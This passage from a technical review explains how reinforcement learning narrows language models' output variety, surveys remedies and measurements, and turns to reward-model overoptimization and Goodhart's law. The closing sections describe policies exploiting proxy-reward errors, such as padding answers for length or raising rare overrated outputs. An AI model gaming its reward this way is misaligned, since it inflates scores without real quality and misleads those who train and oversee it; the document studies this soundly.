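They analyse a simplified learner that chooses directly among final outcomes, with a separate logit for each. Under gradient training, the odds of outcomes i and j change at the rate

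d/dt log(p_i / p_j) = p_i × a_i − p_j × a_j

where p is an outcome's current probability and a is its reward minus the current average reward. The probability appears because a common outcome turns up in more samples and so receives more updates.

In the example with methods A and B, the average reward starts at 0.4, so both methods have an advantage of 0.6. The push on A is 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18, and the push on B is 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06. A therefore gains on B although they are equally good. Solving the equation for this example gives the following odds:

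| Wrong answers remaining | Odds of A to B, average reward alone | Odds of A to B, exact tilting |
|---|---|---|
| 60% (start) | 3 to 1 | 3 to 1 |
| 10% | 8 to 1 | 3 to 1 |
| 1% | 24 to 1 | 3 to 1 |
| 0.1% | 74 to 1 | 3 to 1 |

By the time wrong answers are down to 1%, B's share of the correct answers has fallen from 25% to 4%. This is probably part of why models trained to write 1 or 2 settled on one number, although those runs also had a KL penalty, which opposes the drift.

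Sinha and colleagues' equation supports a slightly weaker conclusion than their claim that collapse is inevitable, because the advantages shrink and the drift slows as wrong answers disappear. There would be no drift if every outcome earned the same reward from the start.

The equation can also give a common answer a larger push than a better one. Suppose the common answer appears 60% of the time and earns a reward of 0.8, the better one appears 10% of the time and earns 1, and all other answers earn nothing. The common answer then gets a push of 0.132 and the better one 0.042. In theory the better answer recovers later, because the average reward climbs toward 0.8 and leaves the common answer with almost no advantage. But in a run that samples only eight answers per question, the better answer may have stopped appearing by then.

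A small experiment by Sinha and colleagues separates the effect of frequency from that of quality. They used GRPO to train a program to move through a grid to either of two equally rewarded end points, one reachable by 35 paths and the other by 7. The program reached both early in training but ended up going to the one with 35 paths nearly 100% of the time, despite a bonus for entropy. An idea that a language model can express in many ways may have a similar advantage.

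### Changing the reward to keep good answers

GX-Chen and colleagues' remedy, Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), changes the rewards so that the target itself is varied. The trainer sets a threshold for a good answer and picks as the anchor, z, the good answer that was most likely under the base model. Every good answer y then gets the reward

R(z) + β × (log p0(z) − log p0(y))

Putting this into the tilting formula cancels p0(y), so all good answers become equally likely in the target. With β = 0.1 and method A as the anchor, the reward for method B rises from 1 to 1.11. Answers below the threshold keep their ordinary reward.

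Many of the MARA runs on the task of writing 1 or 2 produced the two numbers about equally often. GX-Chen and colleagues also trained a small chat model on everyday requests, using a reward model to score its answers, and then tested it on creative questions with a different reward model. RLOO, which appears in the table, is closely related to GRPO.

| | Test reward | Variety of wording | Variety of meaning | Distinct kinds of answer |
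|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1.17 | 0.413 | 0.220 | 4.01 |
| GRPO | 1.32 | 0.497 | 0.193 | 3.96 |
| RLOO | 1.28 | 0.514 | 0.192 | 3.88 |
| MARA, reverse KL | 1.45 | 0.543 | 0.186 | 4.14 |
| MARA, forward KL | 1.60 | 0.568 | 0.193 | 4.62 |

MARA gave the highest test rewards and more distinct kinds of answer, but diversity of meaning, measured with embeddings, fell under every method, including MARA. One likely reason is that MARA evens out the probabilities of texts and counts two paraphrases of one idea as two texts, so an idea with a thousand good wordings still gets a thousand times the probability of an idea with only one.

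Sinha and colleagues' method, inverse probability scaling, divides each answer's reward by the share of answers in the group that reached the same outcome, whatever their wording. Suppose correct answers have a reward of 1, and 12 of 16 answers reach outcome A, 3 reach B and 1 is wrong. Each A answer receives 1 / 0.75 = 1.33 and each B answer receives 1 / 0.1875 = 5.33, so the rewards for each outcome total 16. In the simplified learner, this leads to outcome probabilities proportional to the original rewards. A floor on the estimated share prevents very rare outcomes from producing very large rewards.

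The researchers tested it with a 4-billion-parameter model on puzzles that have several valid solutions, all of which they could list. For example, the model had to propose causal graphs that fit some observations, or stacks of blocks that match a view from above. The table shows the percentage of valid solutions that appeared in samples from the trained model.

| | Causal graphs | Block structures | Logical expressions |
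|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 16.0 | 31.6 | 9.5 |
| FlowRL | 12.8 | 26.9 | 10.7 |
| GRPO with inverse probability scaling | 43.9 | 90.0 | 60.7 |

FlowRL, an earlier method designed to match a distribution of rewards, did no better than GRPO overall. The gains from scaling are large but depend on the settings. On the causal graphs, groups of 4 answers recovered only 17.6% of the solutions, while larger groups recovered between 25.6% and 43.9%.

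Both teams also tested their methods on drug molecule design, comparing them with an established algorithm called REINVENT. On one task, MARA raised the number of distinct high-scoring molecules only modestly, from 6,569 to 6,834. On another, Sinha and colleagues report an increase from 1 to 1,478. I'd put little weight on that figure, because REINVENT had not found 100 such molecules after 5,000 evaluations in their test, but needed only about 1,400 evaluations to do so in GX-Chen and colleagues' test of a task with the same name.

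Inverse probability scaling requires a way to decide when two answers are the same outcome. This is easy for a causal graph or a final number, but much harder for advice or an essay. The method also gives the same total reward to every outcome the checker accepts, so with a flawed checker, the model would spread probability over wrong answers that the checker accepts.

### The entropy-performance law

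The best-known measurements of how variety falls during training come from *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, by Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025). They trained 11 open models, with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, on maths and programming problems and tracked token entropy, the model's average uncertainty about the next token.

Entropy fell sharply at the start of every run and then approached zero. On average, 73% of the fall and 76% of the improvement in test scores came in the first 200 of 2,400 updates. After 800 updates, both figures were above 93%, so entropy and test scores changed very little in the last two thirds of training.

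The relation between test score R and entropy H fitted a simple curve:

R = −a × exp(H) + b

The constants a and b depend on the model and its training data. Three different algorithms produced the same curve. The exponential of entropy, exp(H), is the effective number of choices per token, so the law roughly means that the score rises in a straight line as that number falls. When H reaches zero, exp(H) is 1 and the score reaches its ceiling of b − a. With invented values of a = 0.2 and b = 0.7, lowering entropy from 0.5 to 0.1 raises the score from 37% to 48%, and lowering it to zero adds only 2 more points.

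The law's predictions were also accurate. Cui and colleagues fitted it to the first 36 steps of training and extrapolated over the next 200, with a typical error of 0.9 percentage points in maths and 1.2 in programming.

This shows that score and entropy move together when nobody intervenes, but not that a model must lose entropy to improve. In *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025) added an entropy bonus that switched on only when entropy fell below its level before training. Entropy then stayed around that level, and accuracy on AIME 2024, a maths competition, rose higher than without the bonus. They also found that the correlation between entropy and average accuracy ranged from −0.89 in programming to +0.63 in following instructions. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) notes that other researchers have improved models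 by deliberately minimising entropy. The ceiling therefore describes one way of training, and Cui and colleagues say that the law may not be universal.

### Why the updates lower entropy

Petrenko, Lipkin and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning*, show that many algorithms of this family reduce entropy as they train. Cui and colleagues explain the fall with a covariance. For a simplified model with a separate logit for every choice, one small update with learning rate η changes entropy by about

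−η × Cov(log p, p × A)

where p is the probability of a choice and A is its advantage. (For a related algorithm, the second term is A alone, and the practical remedies use that version.) If likely choices tend to have high advantages, the covariance is positive and entropy falls. The effect of a single update depends on which choice it changes:

| | Positive advantage | Negative advantage |
|---|---|---|
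| Likely choice | entropy falls | entropy rises |
| Rare choice | entropy rises | entropy falls |

Pretrained models are usually right more often when they are confident, so reward tends to go to answers that were already likely. When Cui and colleagues tracked the covariance in a 7-billion-parameter model, it stayed positive throughout training, and its curve closely resembled the curve for the fall in entropy. The covariance was higher for easy questions than for hard ones.

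Jin, Gao and colleagues conclude from theory and experiments that tokens with positive advantages are the main cause of entropy collapse. Negative updates can raise or lower entropy. Most should raise it, because a model samples likely tokens most often, and penalizing a likely token spreads its probability over the alternatives. Penalizing a rare token lowers entropy because it removes an alternative.

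The clipping experiments by Jin, Gao and colleagues illustrate both cases. With the usual limit of 20%, a rare token at 1% can rise only to 1.2% before the updates stop helping it. Raising the upper limit to 28% prevented the collapse and increased entropy. Raising the lower limit to 28%, which let penalties reduce rare tokens further, produced the worst collapse of any setting. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy* (2025) proves that clipping shifts entropy in these directions even if the rewards are random. Part of the loss of variety can thus come from clipping, a technical safeguard, rather than from what the trainers reward.

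In Jin, Gao and colleagues' runs, reusing each batch for more updates amplified any existing rise or fall in entropy, and added less than 1 percentage point to average accuracy on new maths problems. Training on less varied questions lowered entropy. As entropy collapsed, the model became more confident in both correct and incorrect answers, and the gap in confidence between them narrowed.

### Limiting the tokens that matter most

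A few tokens account for most of the effect. At the first step of one run, the average covariance was 0.003 over all tokens but 5.65 among the top 0.02%. Cui and colleagues therefore propose two methods that restrict only a small fraction of tokens. Clip-Cov picks 0.02% of tokens at random from those with high covariance and excludes them from the update. KL-Cov selects the tokens with the highest covariance (0.2% of them in the smaller model and 0.02% in the larger) and penalises changes to their probabilities.

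They compared both with plain GRPO and with the higher upper clipping limit. The table gives average scores on seven maths tests.

| | 7 billion parameters | 32 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 38.6 | 45.8 |
| Higher upper limit | 38.8 | 47.2 |
| Clip-Cov | 40.4 | 50.3 |
| KL-Cov | 40.6 | 52.2 |

KL-Cov kept entropy more than ten times as high as the level where plain GRPO plateaued. Scores improved most for the larger model on the hardest tests, such as AIME 2024, where its score rose from 21.8 to 36.8. Cui and colleagues suggest that the larger model had more unused ability to explore. But they found no relation between the entropy level they maintained and the score, so nobody yet knows how much entropy a run should keep.

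Jin, Gao and colleagues controlled entropy while keeping accuracy competitive by giving different weights to tokens with positive advantages. *Reasoning with Exploration* (2025) instead adds an entropy term to each token's advantage. It found high entropy at words that connect or redirect an argument, such as "first", "because" and "however", and the added term encourages the model to explore at those words.

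These methods slow collapse more reliably than they prevent it. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical account of training runs, describes a run with Clip-Cov that did well early on, but then its response length collapsed. In a run without Clip-Cov, entropy stayed high but accuracy fluctuated.

### Entropy explosion

The traditional remedy in reinforcement learning is to add an entropy bonus to the objective, but Cui and colleagues found it hard to tune. Weights of 0.0001 and 0.001 had little effect, while 0.01 made entropy explode. A weight of 0.005 kept entropy stable, but the model scored no better than with other methods. A KL penalty toward the base model also stabilised entropy but lowered accuracy.

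GX-Chen and colleagues' formulas suggest why an entropy bonus can fail this way. With a KL penalty of weight β and an entropy bonus of weight η, the target is proportional to

p0(y)^(β/(β+η)) × exp(R(y) / (β+η))

The entropy bonus flattens the base distribution. Without a KL penalty, β is zero and the base distribution disappears from the formula, so any two texts with the same reward become equally likely. A maths checker gives 0 to both a fluent wrong answer and a string of random tokens, and it may give 1 to a correct result that follows a page of nonsense. This target doesn't favour readable text, and unreadable texts vastly outnumber readable ones. A strong bonus can therefore prevent diversity collapse but make the model produce unreadable text instead.

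### Token entropy and variety of ideas

A model can produce varied ideas and still have low token entropy. For example, a model might solve a problem by algebra half the time and by geometry half the time, with its first token determining the method. If every later token is certain, a 500-token solution has an average token entropy of log 2 / 500, or about 0.0014 nats. A second model might always use algebra but choose evenly between two synonyms at every token. Its average token entropy would be 0.69 nats, 500 times as high.

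In real training runs, token entropy and the diversity of responses often fall together. Jin, Gao and colleagues found a strong positive correlation between them, so a sharp fall in token entropy is a useful warning that responses are becoming less diverse. Token entropy is less useful as a training target. MARA increased variety of wording without restoring variety of meaning. Sinha and colleagues' grid program showed nearly the reverse pattern, visiting both end points about equally often but using only a few of the paths to each.

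## How much variety post-training removes, and how much was worth keeping

Post-training, which turns a text predictor into an assistant, usually has several stages, and reinforcement learning is only one of them. To find out how much variety each stage removes, researchers sample replies from the same model before and after it, since explaining why reinforcement learning narrows a model doesn't show how much each stage contributes.

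In an early comparison from 2023, Robert Kirk and colleagues compared supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains a model to imitate example answers, with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains it against a reward learned from people's preferences. According to the summary in *Controlling the Diversity-Quality Trade-Off of LLMs by Merging Models* (2026), the RLHF models generalised better but gave less varied outputs than the SFT models. The drop was larger among replies to a single prompt than among replies to different prompts. The comparison doesn't measure how much variety SFT had already removed, so it can't establish that reinforcement learning is the main cause of the loss, even though the results suggest it.

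### One base model, three kinds of training

The developers of Olmo 3 published a copy of the model after each training stage, so Karouzos and colleagues could measure them all. They tested 13 copies, each with 7 billion parameters, on 15 tasks, including maths, programming, news summaries and stories. For each prompt they drew 16 replies, removed any reasoning before the final answer, and computed the mean embedding distance between the replies.

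The copies come from three lines of training that share one base model:

- **Think** reasons at length before it answers. Its SFT stage uses about 2.3 million examples written by two other models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1.
- **Instruct** answers directly. It starts from the Think model as it stood after SFT, then trains on another 2.2 million examples from a wider range of sources.
- **RL-Zero** skips the imitation of examples and applies reinforcement learning straight to the base model. It has six versions, which differ in what they reward and how long they train.

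After SFT, Think and Instruct both go through direct preference optimization (DPO), which fits a model to pairs of better and worse answers without a separate reward model. Both finish with reinforcement learning, with rewards that come from automatic checks. The table shows how much variety each stage added or removed, as a percentage of the base model's variety, averaged over the 15 tasks.

| | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety kept at the end |
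|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | not used | not used | −7 | 93% |

In both lines that used all three stages, reinforcement learning changed average variety by only 4 or 5 points. SFT caused most of the loss in Think, and SFT and DPO together caused most of it in Instruct. So reinforcement learning was not the main cause of collapse in these models, although it had a large effect on some tasks. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, it removed 37 points of Instruct's variety.

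The SFT figures suggest that the training examples matter more than the method. Instruct's SFT stage raised variety from 38% of the base model's level to 62%, while the other SFT stage reduced it.

Training on examples from only two teacher models could greatly reduce a model's variety even if SFT worked perfectly. If one teacher always recommended a hike for a free Saturday and the other always recommended a museum, a model that imitated both perfectly would give only those two answers, no matter how many examples it trained on. Real teachers vary more than this, but Karouzos and colleagues still advise developers who value variety to draw examples from many differently trained models.

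The two sets of examples differ in format and content as well as in number of teachers, and the number of teachers wasn't tested on its own. Broader examples didn't leave more variety at the end. DPO removed much of the variety Instruct had regained, and Instruct finished with slightly less than Think.

The 93% for RL-Zero is weaker evidence than it looks, because reinforcement learning changed most of these models very little, and a model that has barely changed will keep most of its variety. The base model solved 56% of GSM8K problems on its first attempt. The RL-Zero versions solved between 50% and 61%, compared with 93% for Think and 80% for Instruct.

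Reasoning before answering doesn't seem to explain Think's loss of variety. When Karouzos and colleagues suppressed the reasoning, accuracy fell and variety stayed low on most tasks, so they conclude that the collapse is in the model's weights and that developers can't undo it by changing the answer format. Summaries were an exception. On one set of Reddit posts, their variety doubled from 0.161 to 0.323, close to the base model's 0.353, but they also got much worse. The share that a judge model preferred to the reference summary fell from 38% to 12.5%.

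### Wrong answers removed and right answers narrowed

A fall in variety can be an improvement. If half of a model's answers to a sum are wrong in different ways, correcting them makes the answers more alike without losing anything useful. Karouzos and colleagues therefore measured variety twice on six tasks with checkable answers, first among all 16 answers and then among only the correct ones.

On GSM8K, for example, Instruct's variety among all answers was 0.094 lower than the base model's, and its variety among correct answers was 0.061 lower. About 65% of the loss was narrowing among correct answers, and the rest came from removing errors. The last column below gives this percentage for each task, calculated from the published scores for the finished Instruct model.

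| Task | All answers, base → Instruct | Correct answers, base → Instruct | Share of loss among correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following format instructions (IFEval) | 0.349 → 0.154 | 0.333 → 0.155 | 91% |
| Algebra (MATH) | 0.146 → 0.057 | 0.119 → 0.057 | 70% |
| Grade-school maths (GSM8K) | 0.172 → 0.078 | 0.135 → 0.074 | 65% |
| Short programs (MBPP) | 0.291 → 0.069 | 0.196 → 0.058 | 62% |
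| Geometry (MATH) | 0.198 → 0.101 | 0.145 → 0.087 | 60% |
| Short programs (HumanEval) | 0.411 → 0.093 | 0.123 → 0.091 | 10% |

For most tasks, the share of lost variety that Karouzos and colleagues attribute to narrowing is similar to what their scores imply. They give 83% for IFEval, 57–64% for maths and under 10% for HumanEval. They give 38% for MBPP, but this is probably the share due to removing errors, since their scores imply about 62% for narrowing.

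A large percentage loss of variety can be small in absolute terms. Among correct GSM8K answers, the effective number of different answers fell only from 1.7 in the base model to 1.3 in Think. These figures are also not quite comparable, because variety among correct answers can be computed only for problems a model solved at least twice, and the base model had fewer of these.

After extended training on programming, one of the RL-Zero models solved 66.5% of HumanEval problems on the first attempt, up from 1.6%. Variety among all its programs was 0.439, slightly above the base model's 0.411. But variety among its correct programs was 0.071, against 0.123 for the base model (a figure based on few problems). The remaining wrong programs were so varied that the overall score did not reflect some narrowing among the correct ones.

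Embedding distance can also miss differences in approach. In *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked 17 people with engineering-related degrees whether pairs of correct maths solutions used the same approach. Common diversity scores sometimes rated two solutions that used the same approach as more different than two that used different approaches. The researchers therefore had GPT-5.2 sort solutions by approach, and its judgments matched the human labels on 85% of pairs.

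With this measure, reinforcement learning narrowed the range of correct solutions. Among 16 correct solutions from a 3-billion-parameter model, the average number of approaches fell from 2.30 to 1.79 after training with GRPO. In a 7-billion-parameter model it fell from 1.96 to 1.76. Both models also became much more accurate, and the larger one's first-attempt accuracy rose from 19% to 37%. Lee and colleagues tested three training variants that also reward diversity, but all three left the larger model with fewer approaches than plain GRPO did. So the small average effect of reinforcement learning in Olmo 3 shouldn't be taken as a general rule.

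### Stories and contested questions

Writing tasks have no correct answers to filter by, so researchers have to compare quality and variety directly. On a set of story prompts, Karouzos and colleagues found that the effective number of different stories among 16 samples fell from 6.9 in the base model to 2.6 in both Think and Instruct. GPT-4.1 mini, used as a judge, picked their stories over the base model's 97% of the time. RL-Zero kept all of the base model's variety but won only about half of its comparisons.

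Post-training thus gave better stories of fewer kinds. That helps a reader who wants one story but may hurt a writer who wants 16 different ideas. The high win rate doesn't show that the gain in quality required the loss of variety, because post-training also changed much else about the model.

On PRISM, a collection of prompts about values and controversial topics, Think and Instruct each kept only 22% of the base model's variety. The effective number of different replies fell from 4.6 to 1.6. Think's scores on other tasks only partly support Karouzos and colleagues' description of value-laden tasks as its steepest losses. It kept 52% of its variety on WildBench, which they also class as value-laden, and only 20% on a news summary task unrelated to values.

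A contradiction score above 1 means that pairs of replies conflict more than they agree. The base model scored 1.09 on PRISM, Think 1.04 and Instruct 0.95. So Think's replies still conflicted slightly on balance, even though they had become much more similar in embedding space. They may still express several views or may simply be inconsistent, and the score can't distinguish the two.

### Similarity between models from different companies

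If each model gave a narrow range of answers but that range differed between models, people could recover variety by switching models. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, tested this with more than 70 models and 100 open-ended requests from real chatbot conversations. Each model answered every request 50 times.

A model's replies to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases, on a scale where 1 means identical. Replies from different models were almost as alike, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82 for each pair of models. Some replies were identical. When asked for a motto for a social media page about success and wealth, two versions of the model Qwen both wrote "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself."

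*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) points out that the similarity scores need a better point of comparison. Any two replies to the same request share a topic and usually a format, so comparing them with replies to unrelated requests, which have a similarity of about 0.11, makes a score of 0.8 look more extreme than it is. Schaeffer and colleagues measured pairs that answered the same request with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. The median similarity of these pairs was 0.70 to 0.72, and 20–32% of them exceeded 0.8.

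Some effect remains after this correction. In one of the original tests, 61% of all pairs exceeded 0.8, two to three times the rate for pairs with different ideas. The current version of *Artificial Hivemind* describes its comparison with unrelated requests as a guide to the scale, not a matched baseline.

The two teams also describe the best-known example differently. Jiang and colleagues reported that metaphors about time from 25 models fell into two visible groups, one about rivers and a smaller one about weavers. Schaeffer and colleagues labelled 2,150 replies from 43 of the original study's models and found rivers in 90% and weaving in 3%. The rest used a variety of rarer images. The replies are more concentrated than two equal groups would be, but the alternatives haven't disappeared.

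Nobody knows whether people would give more varied answers to this prompt. They might also compare time to a river, which is one of the oldest metaphors. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers in a small pilot but abandoned it because they suspected that chatbots had written most of the submissions.

University of Copenhagen's *AI chatbots give us a narrow slice of knowledge* (2026) reports that researchers asked 27 models 200 versions of a question on each of 155 topics and extracted about 70 million claims from the answers. Every model gave less varied information than a simple Google search. GPT-5, the most varied model, fell short by at least 18.7%.

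Search results collect pages by many authors, so one model would probably be narrower than a search engine even if post-training had removed no variety. The Copenhagen result is therefore better evidence of what people see when they replace search with a chatbot than of why the answers are narrower. *Artificial Hivemind* doesn't identify a cause either, but lists shared training data, text copied from other models and post-training among the possible causes.

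### Models that talk to each other

Models' output can also narrow without further training. Kong, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse*, let three copies of a model talk for up to 1,000 rounds with no assigned topic, and repeated this with five different models. The conversations kept adding new words, but their meaning stayed close to where it began. Discussions between people on Reddit, matched for topic and length, moved further from their starting point and covered a wider range of meanings.

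The models' conversations became less varied as they went on, but this drop was small compared with the gap between the models and people. On a version of the Vendi score that runs up to 1, the models' conversations fell by 0.02 from early to late rounds, while human discussions scored 0.31 higher than the models'. The two figures come from slightly different calculations, but they suggest the models were much less varied than people from early on.

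Kong and colleagues tried 13 remedies, including sampling more randomly, mixing models from different companies, and steering the models away from agreeing with one another. None reliably restored variety in meaning. The team ran most remedies only three times per model and setting, so it could have missed a modest improvement.

Reinforcement learning for diversity made separate runs differ more, but only because each run degenerated into its own repetitive nonsense. With the most random sampling, one model's vocabulary grew about 36-fold while its measured variety of meaning fell from 0.15 to 0.02.

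The models didn't all converge on the same place. A classifier could still tell which model had written a late passage, and some models drifted in opposite directions, for instance toward individualism or collectivism. A single model continuing its own text also levelled off, so the effect doesn't require conversation between models. Kong and colleagues suggest that a model increasingly copies patterns from earlier text. In one small model, they found that attention heads that retrieve and repeat earlier sequences became more active as the conversation went on.

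### Scores for form and scores for meaning

A diversity score can improve while the range of content stays almost the same. *LLMs and the Homogenization of Teaching* (2026) examined maths problems and essay feedback written by models. SFT meant to increase variety reduced two standard measures of similarity, overlap in wording by 12.6% and embedding similarity by 20.6%. But two of the nine types of maths problem, "compute" and "construct", still made up 96% of the acceptable problems after post-training.

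Changing the prompt can also raise embedding-based scores for variety much more than it raises the number of distinct ideas. Schaeffer and colleagues found that telling a model it was a poet known for startling imagery more than tripled one embedding-based measure of variety, but the effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which was within the noise. The most common idea's share of the replies that could be classified did fall, from 48% to about 35%. A better prompt can therefore recover some lost variety with little effort, though less than the embedding scores indicate.

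Studies also directly disagree about which kind of variety post-training removes. Karouzos and colleagues found richer wording and narrower meaning in their other open-ended tasks, as they had in Olmo 3's stories. *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content* (2025) found that training on preferences reduced variety of wording and grammar but preserved variety of meaning. When it counted only outputs that met a standard of quality, models trained on preferences had more variety of meaning than base or SFT models.

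Part of the disagreement probably comes from how each study treats bad outputs. Suppose a base model writes 16 stories with 16 different plots, but only 4 of the stories are readable. A tuned model writes 16 readable stories with 6 plots. The base model scores higher on an ordinary diversity measure, but the tuned model produces more usable plots (6 against 4). The 2025 study attributes tuned models' advantage to a larger number of good outputs, not to greater variety among them. Both studies can therefore be right about usefulness, but their opposite findings on wording remain unexplained.

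### Which losses do harm

Developers sometimes want a narrow distribution. Dhingra (2026), in *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin*, argues that the value of variety depends on the aim of the task, which may be factual accuracy, usefulness to the user, representation of society, or safety. If a model always states the correct dose of a medicine, or always refuses to help someone poison a neighbour, more variety would make it worse. Removing wrong answers is also desirable, so most of the variety lost on HumanEval was not worth keeping.

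Losing variety does the clearest harm when people need several independent attempts at a problem. A common technique is to sample many answers and keep the most frequent one. On GSM8K, Karouzos and colleagues found that a vote among 16 answers raised the base model's accuracy by 24 points but Think's by only 0.4, because Think's answers were nearly all the same. Even so, a single answer from Think was right 93% of the time, compared with 80% for the base model's vote.

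Post-training can remove useful variety even though each individual answer may be fine, as a comparison at equal accuracy shows. On algebra problems, Think with its reasoning suppressed and one of the RL-Zero models both got about 49% right. The RL-Zero model's correct answers were twice as varied, and voting raised its accuracy by 15 points, compared with 7 for Think. Lee and colleagues similarly found that extra sampling helped more when the candidate solutions took distinct approaches.

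Groups of AI agents have the same weakness when their disagreements are supposed to catch mistakes. *Redundancy Is Not Independence* (2026) gave 25 agents different personas and had them discuss contested topics for ten rounds, then ran the same agents alone. The groups lost more variety of opinion than the lone agents did, and they also ended up more extreme. In 53 runs, every agent that still held a position was on the same side. This combines collapse with exaggeration, since a compromise would have moved the group toward the middle. The agents ran on models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, so stronger models may behave differently.

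In creative work, the loss of variety harms the collection more than any one piece. Karouzos and colleagues cite two experiments from 2024. Co-writing with a post-trained model reduced the variety of content, and people who brainstormed with ChatGPT produced ideas that were less distinct in meaning. These results are more direct evidence than similarity scores for model outputs, because they show that the narrowing carries over into what people produce.

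On contested questions, a loss of variety could plausibly leave out some viewpoints, but low diversity scores don't establish that it has. Suppose a model gives 16 similar replies to a question about abortion. They would score low on variety whether they all set out the main positions fairly or all argued for the same one, and only in the second case would users miss the other positions. Showing that a viewpoint has gone missing therefore requires sorting the replies by the position they take.

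## Optimizing against an imperfect reward model

Because no program can check whether a reply is kind or fair-minded, developers train a second model to predict which replies people prefer, and use its scores as the reward. Even a correct reward can reduce variety, but a reward model also makes mistakes. Optimizing hard for its scores makes overrated replies more common along with good ones, so the replies can get worse while their scores keep rising.

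### How a reward model works

People compare two replies to the same prompt and choose the better one. The reward model is usually a language model with an output layer that produces a single number, r, instead of next-token probabilities. For each comparison, training tries to reduce

loss = log(1 + exp(−(r(chosen) − r(rejected))))

The loss is 0.13 if the chosen reply scores 2 points higher than the rejected one, 0.69 if they tie, and 2.13 if the chosen reply scores 2 points lower.

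Developers use the finished reward model in two main ways. In best-of-n sampling, they keep the highest-scoring of n replies. The KL divergence from the language model's ordinary output is then log n − (n − 1)/n, which is only 5.9 for n = 1,000. In RLHF, they use the scores as rewards for reinforcement learning.

The reward model's score is called a proxy reward because it stands in for what people want. To study its errors, researchers need a second score, the gold reward, which they treat as the truth in their experiment. Reward overoptimization is the stage at which further increases in the proxy reward lower the gold reward.

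### The selection effect

Suppose an answer's proxy score is its true quality plus an independent error, and both follow N(0,1). Because quality and error have the same distribution, each contributes half of the score on average. An answer that scores 3 above average is therefore expected to be only 1.5 better than average.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives the general rule for normal distributions. The share of the extra score that is real equals the variance of quality divided by the sum of the variances of quality and error. If the standard deviation of the errors were half that of quality (variances of 0.25 and 1), 80% of the extra score would be real.

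In the equal-variance example, best-of-n sampling gives these averages:

| n | Proxy score of the chosen answer | Its true quality | Quality if the judge were perfect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 2.51 |
| 10,000 | 5.45 | 2.72 | 3.85 |

As n grows, the reward model overestimates the quality of its top-scoring answer by more and more, but that answer still gets better. Independent errors of this kind waste some of the optimization pressure, but they can't explain why quality would ever fall.

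### Four kinds of Goodhart effect

In its popular form, Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms behind it.

Regressional Goodhart is the selection effect above: choosing for a high proxy also chooses for error. No inexact measure can avoid it.

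Extremal Goodhart happens when selection reaches a region where the old relationship between proxy and goal no longer holds. The proxy may be too simple, like a straight line fitted to a curve that looks straight over the observed range, or the world itself may behave differently at the extremes. A wind gauge, for example, may read too low in winds stronger than it was built for. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares regressional and extremal Goodhart to interpolation and extrapolation, and points out that the extremal kind is harder to anticipate because behaviour changes sharply as the system scales up.

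Causal Goodhart happens when someone raises the proxy in a way that doesn't affect the goal, as when a teacher raises students' grades by changing them in the register, which teaches the students nothing. Adversarial Goodhart requires another agent with its own aims. In a well-known story, people in colonial India bred cobras to collect a bounty on dead ones.

Answer length can produce several of these effects. Gao and colleagues imagine a reward model that learns to always score longer answers higher because longer answers won throughout its training data. Extremal Goodhart occurs past the length at which longer answers stop being better. If long answers won only because they contained more information, padding an answer is an example of causal Goodhart, since it raises the score without making the answer more useful.

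### When a few errors are enormous

The s/2 result also depends on very large errors being very rare. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding x eventually falls more slowly than any exponential exp(−tx). Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that when the proxy's error is heavy-tailed, a model can reach an arbitrarily high average proxy reward with almost no KL divergence and almost no gain in quality.

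Their construction raises the probability of a few outputs with enormous errors. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the error exceeds x with probability 1/x³, so an error above one million has a probability of 10⁻¹⁸. Raising that probability to 1 in 10,000, while leaving the other outputs in their old proportions, increases the average proxy reward by about 150, because errors above one million average 1.5 million. 9,999 outputs in 10,000 are as good as before. The KL divergence is only about 0.003, so a KL penalty hardly discourages this change. If scores were normally distributed with standard deviation 1, the same KL divergence could raise the average by only 0.08.

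The theorem shows that such models exist, but not that training produces them. Kwa and colleagues also prove that weakening the KL penalty raises quality without limit if quality and error are independent, both have light tails, and quality has no upper limit.

Public reward models seem to be on the safer side of this divide. Kwa and colleagues used Starling, a 7-billion-parameter reward model, to score 16,000 texts written by Llama 7B-chat, and the scores were roughly normally distributed. They also searched for token sequences with extreme scores. The best one was so improbable that using it 1% of the time would require a KL divergence of about 13 and raise the average score by only about 0.02. However, a stronger search might find more exploitable sequences, and the scores of 30,000 random strings were harder to classify.

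Independence is the weaker assumption. Suppose that quality follows N(0,1), that the error has a standard deviation of 2 for answers with a quality between −1 and 1, and that all other answers have no error. The reward model is then right on average at every level of quality, and its errors have light tails. But under strong selection, almost all the winners are mediocre answers with inflated scores, because excellent answers have no error to raise theirs.

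El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of the law, in which over-optimizing is useless for the goal, from a strong form, in which it is harmful. They prove that the tail of the error distribution determines which form applies. However, the experiments with gold rewards show that light tails alone don't rule out harm.

### The gold reward experiments

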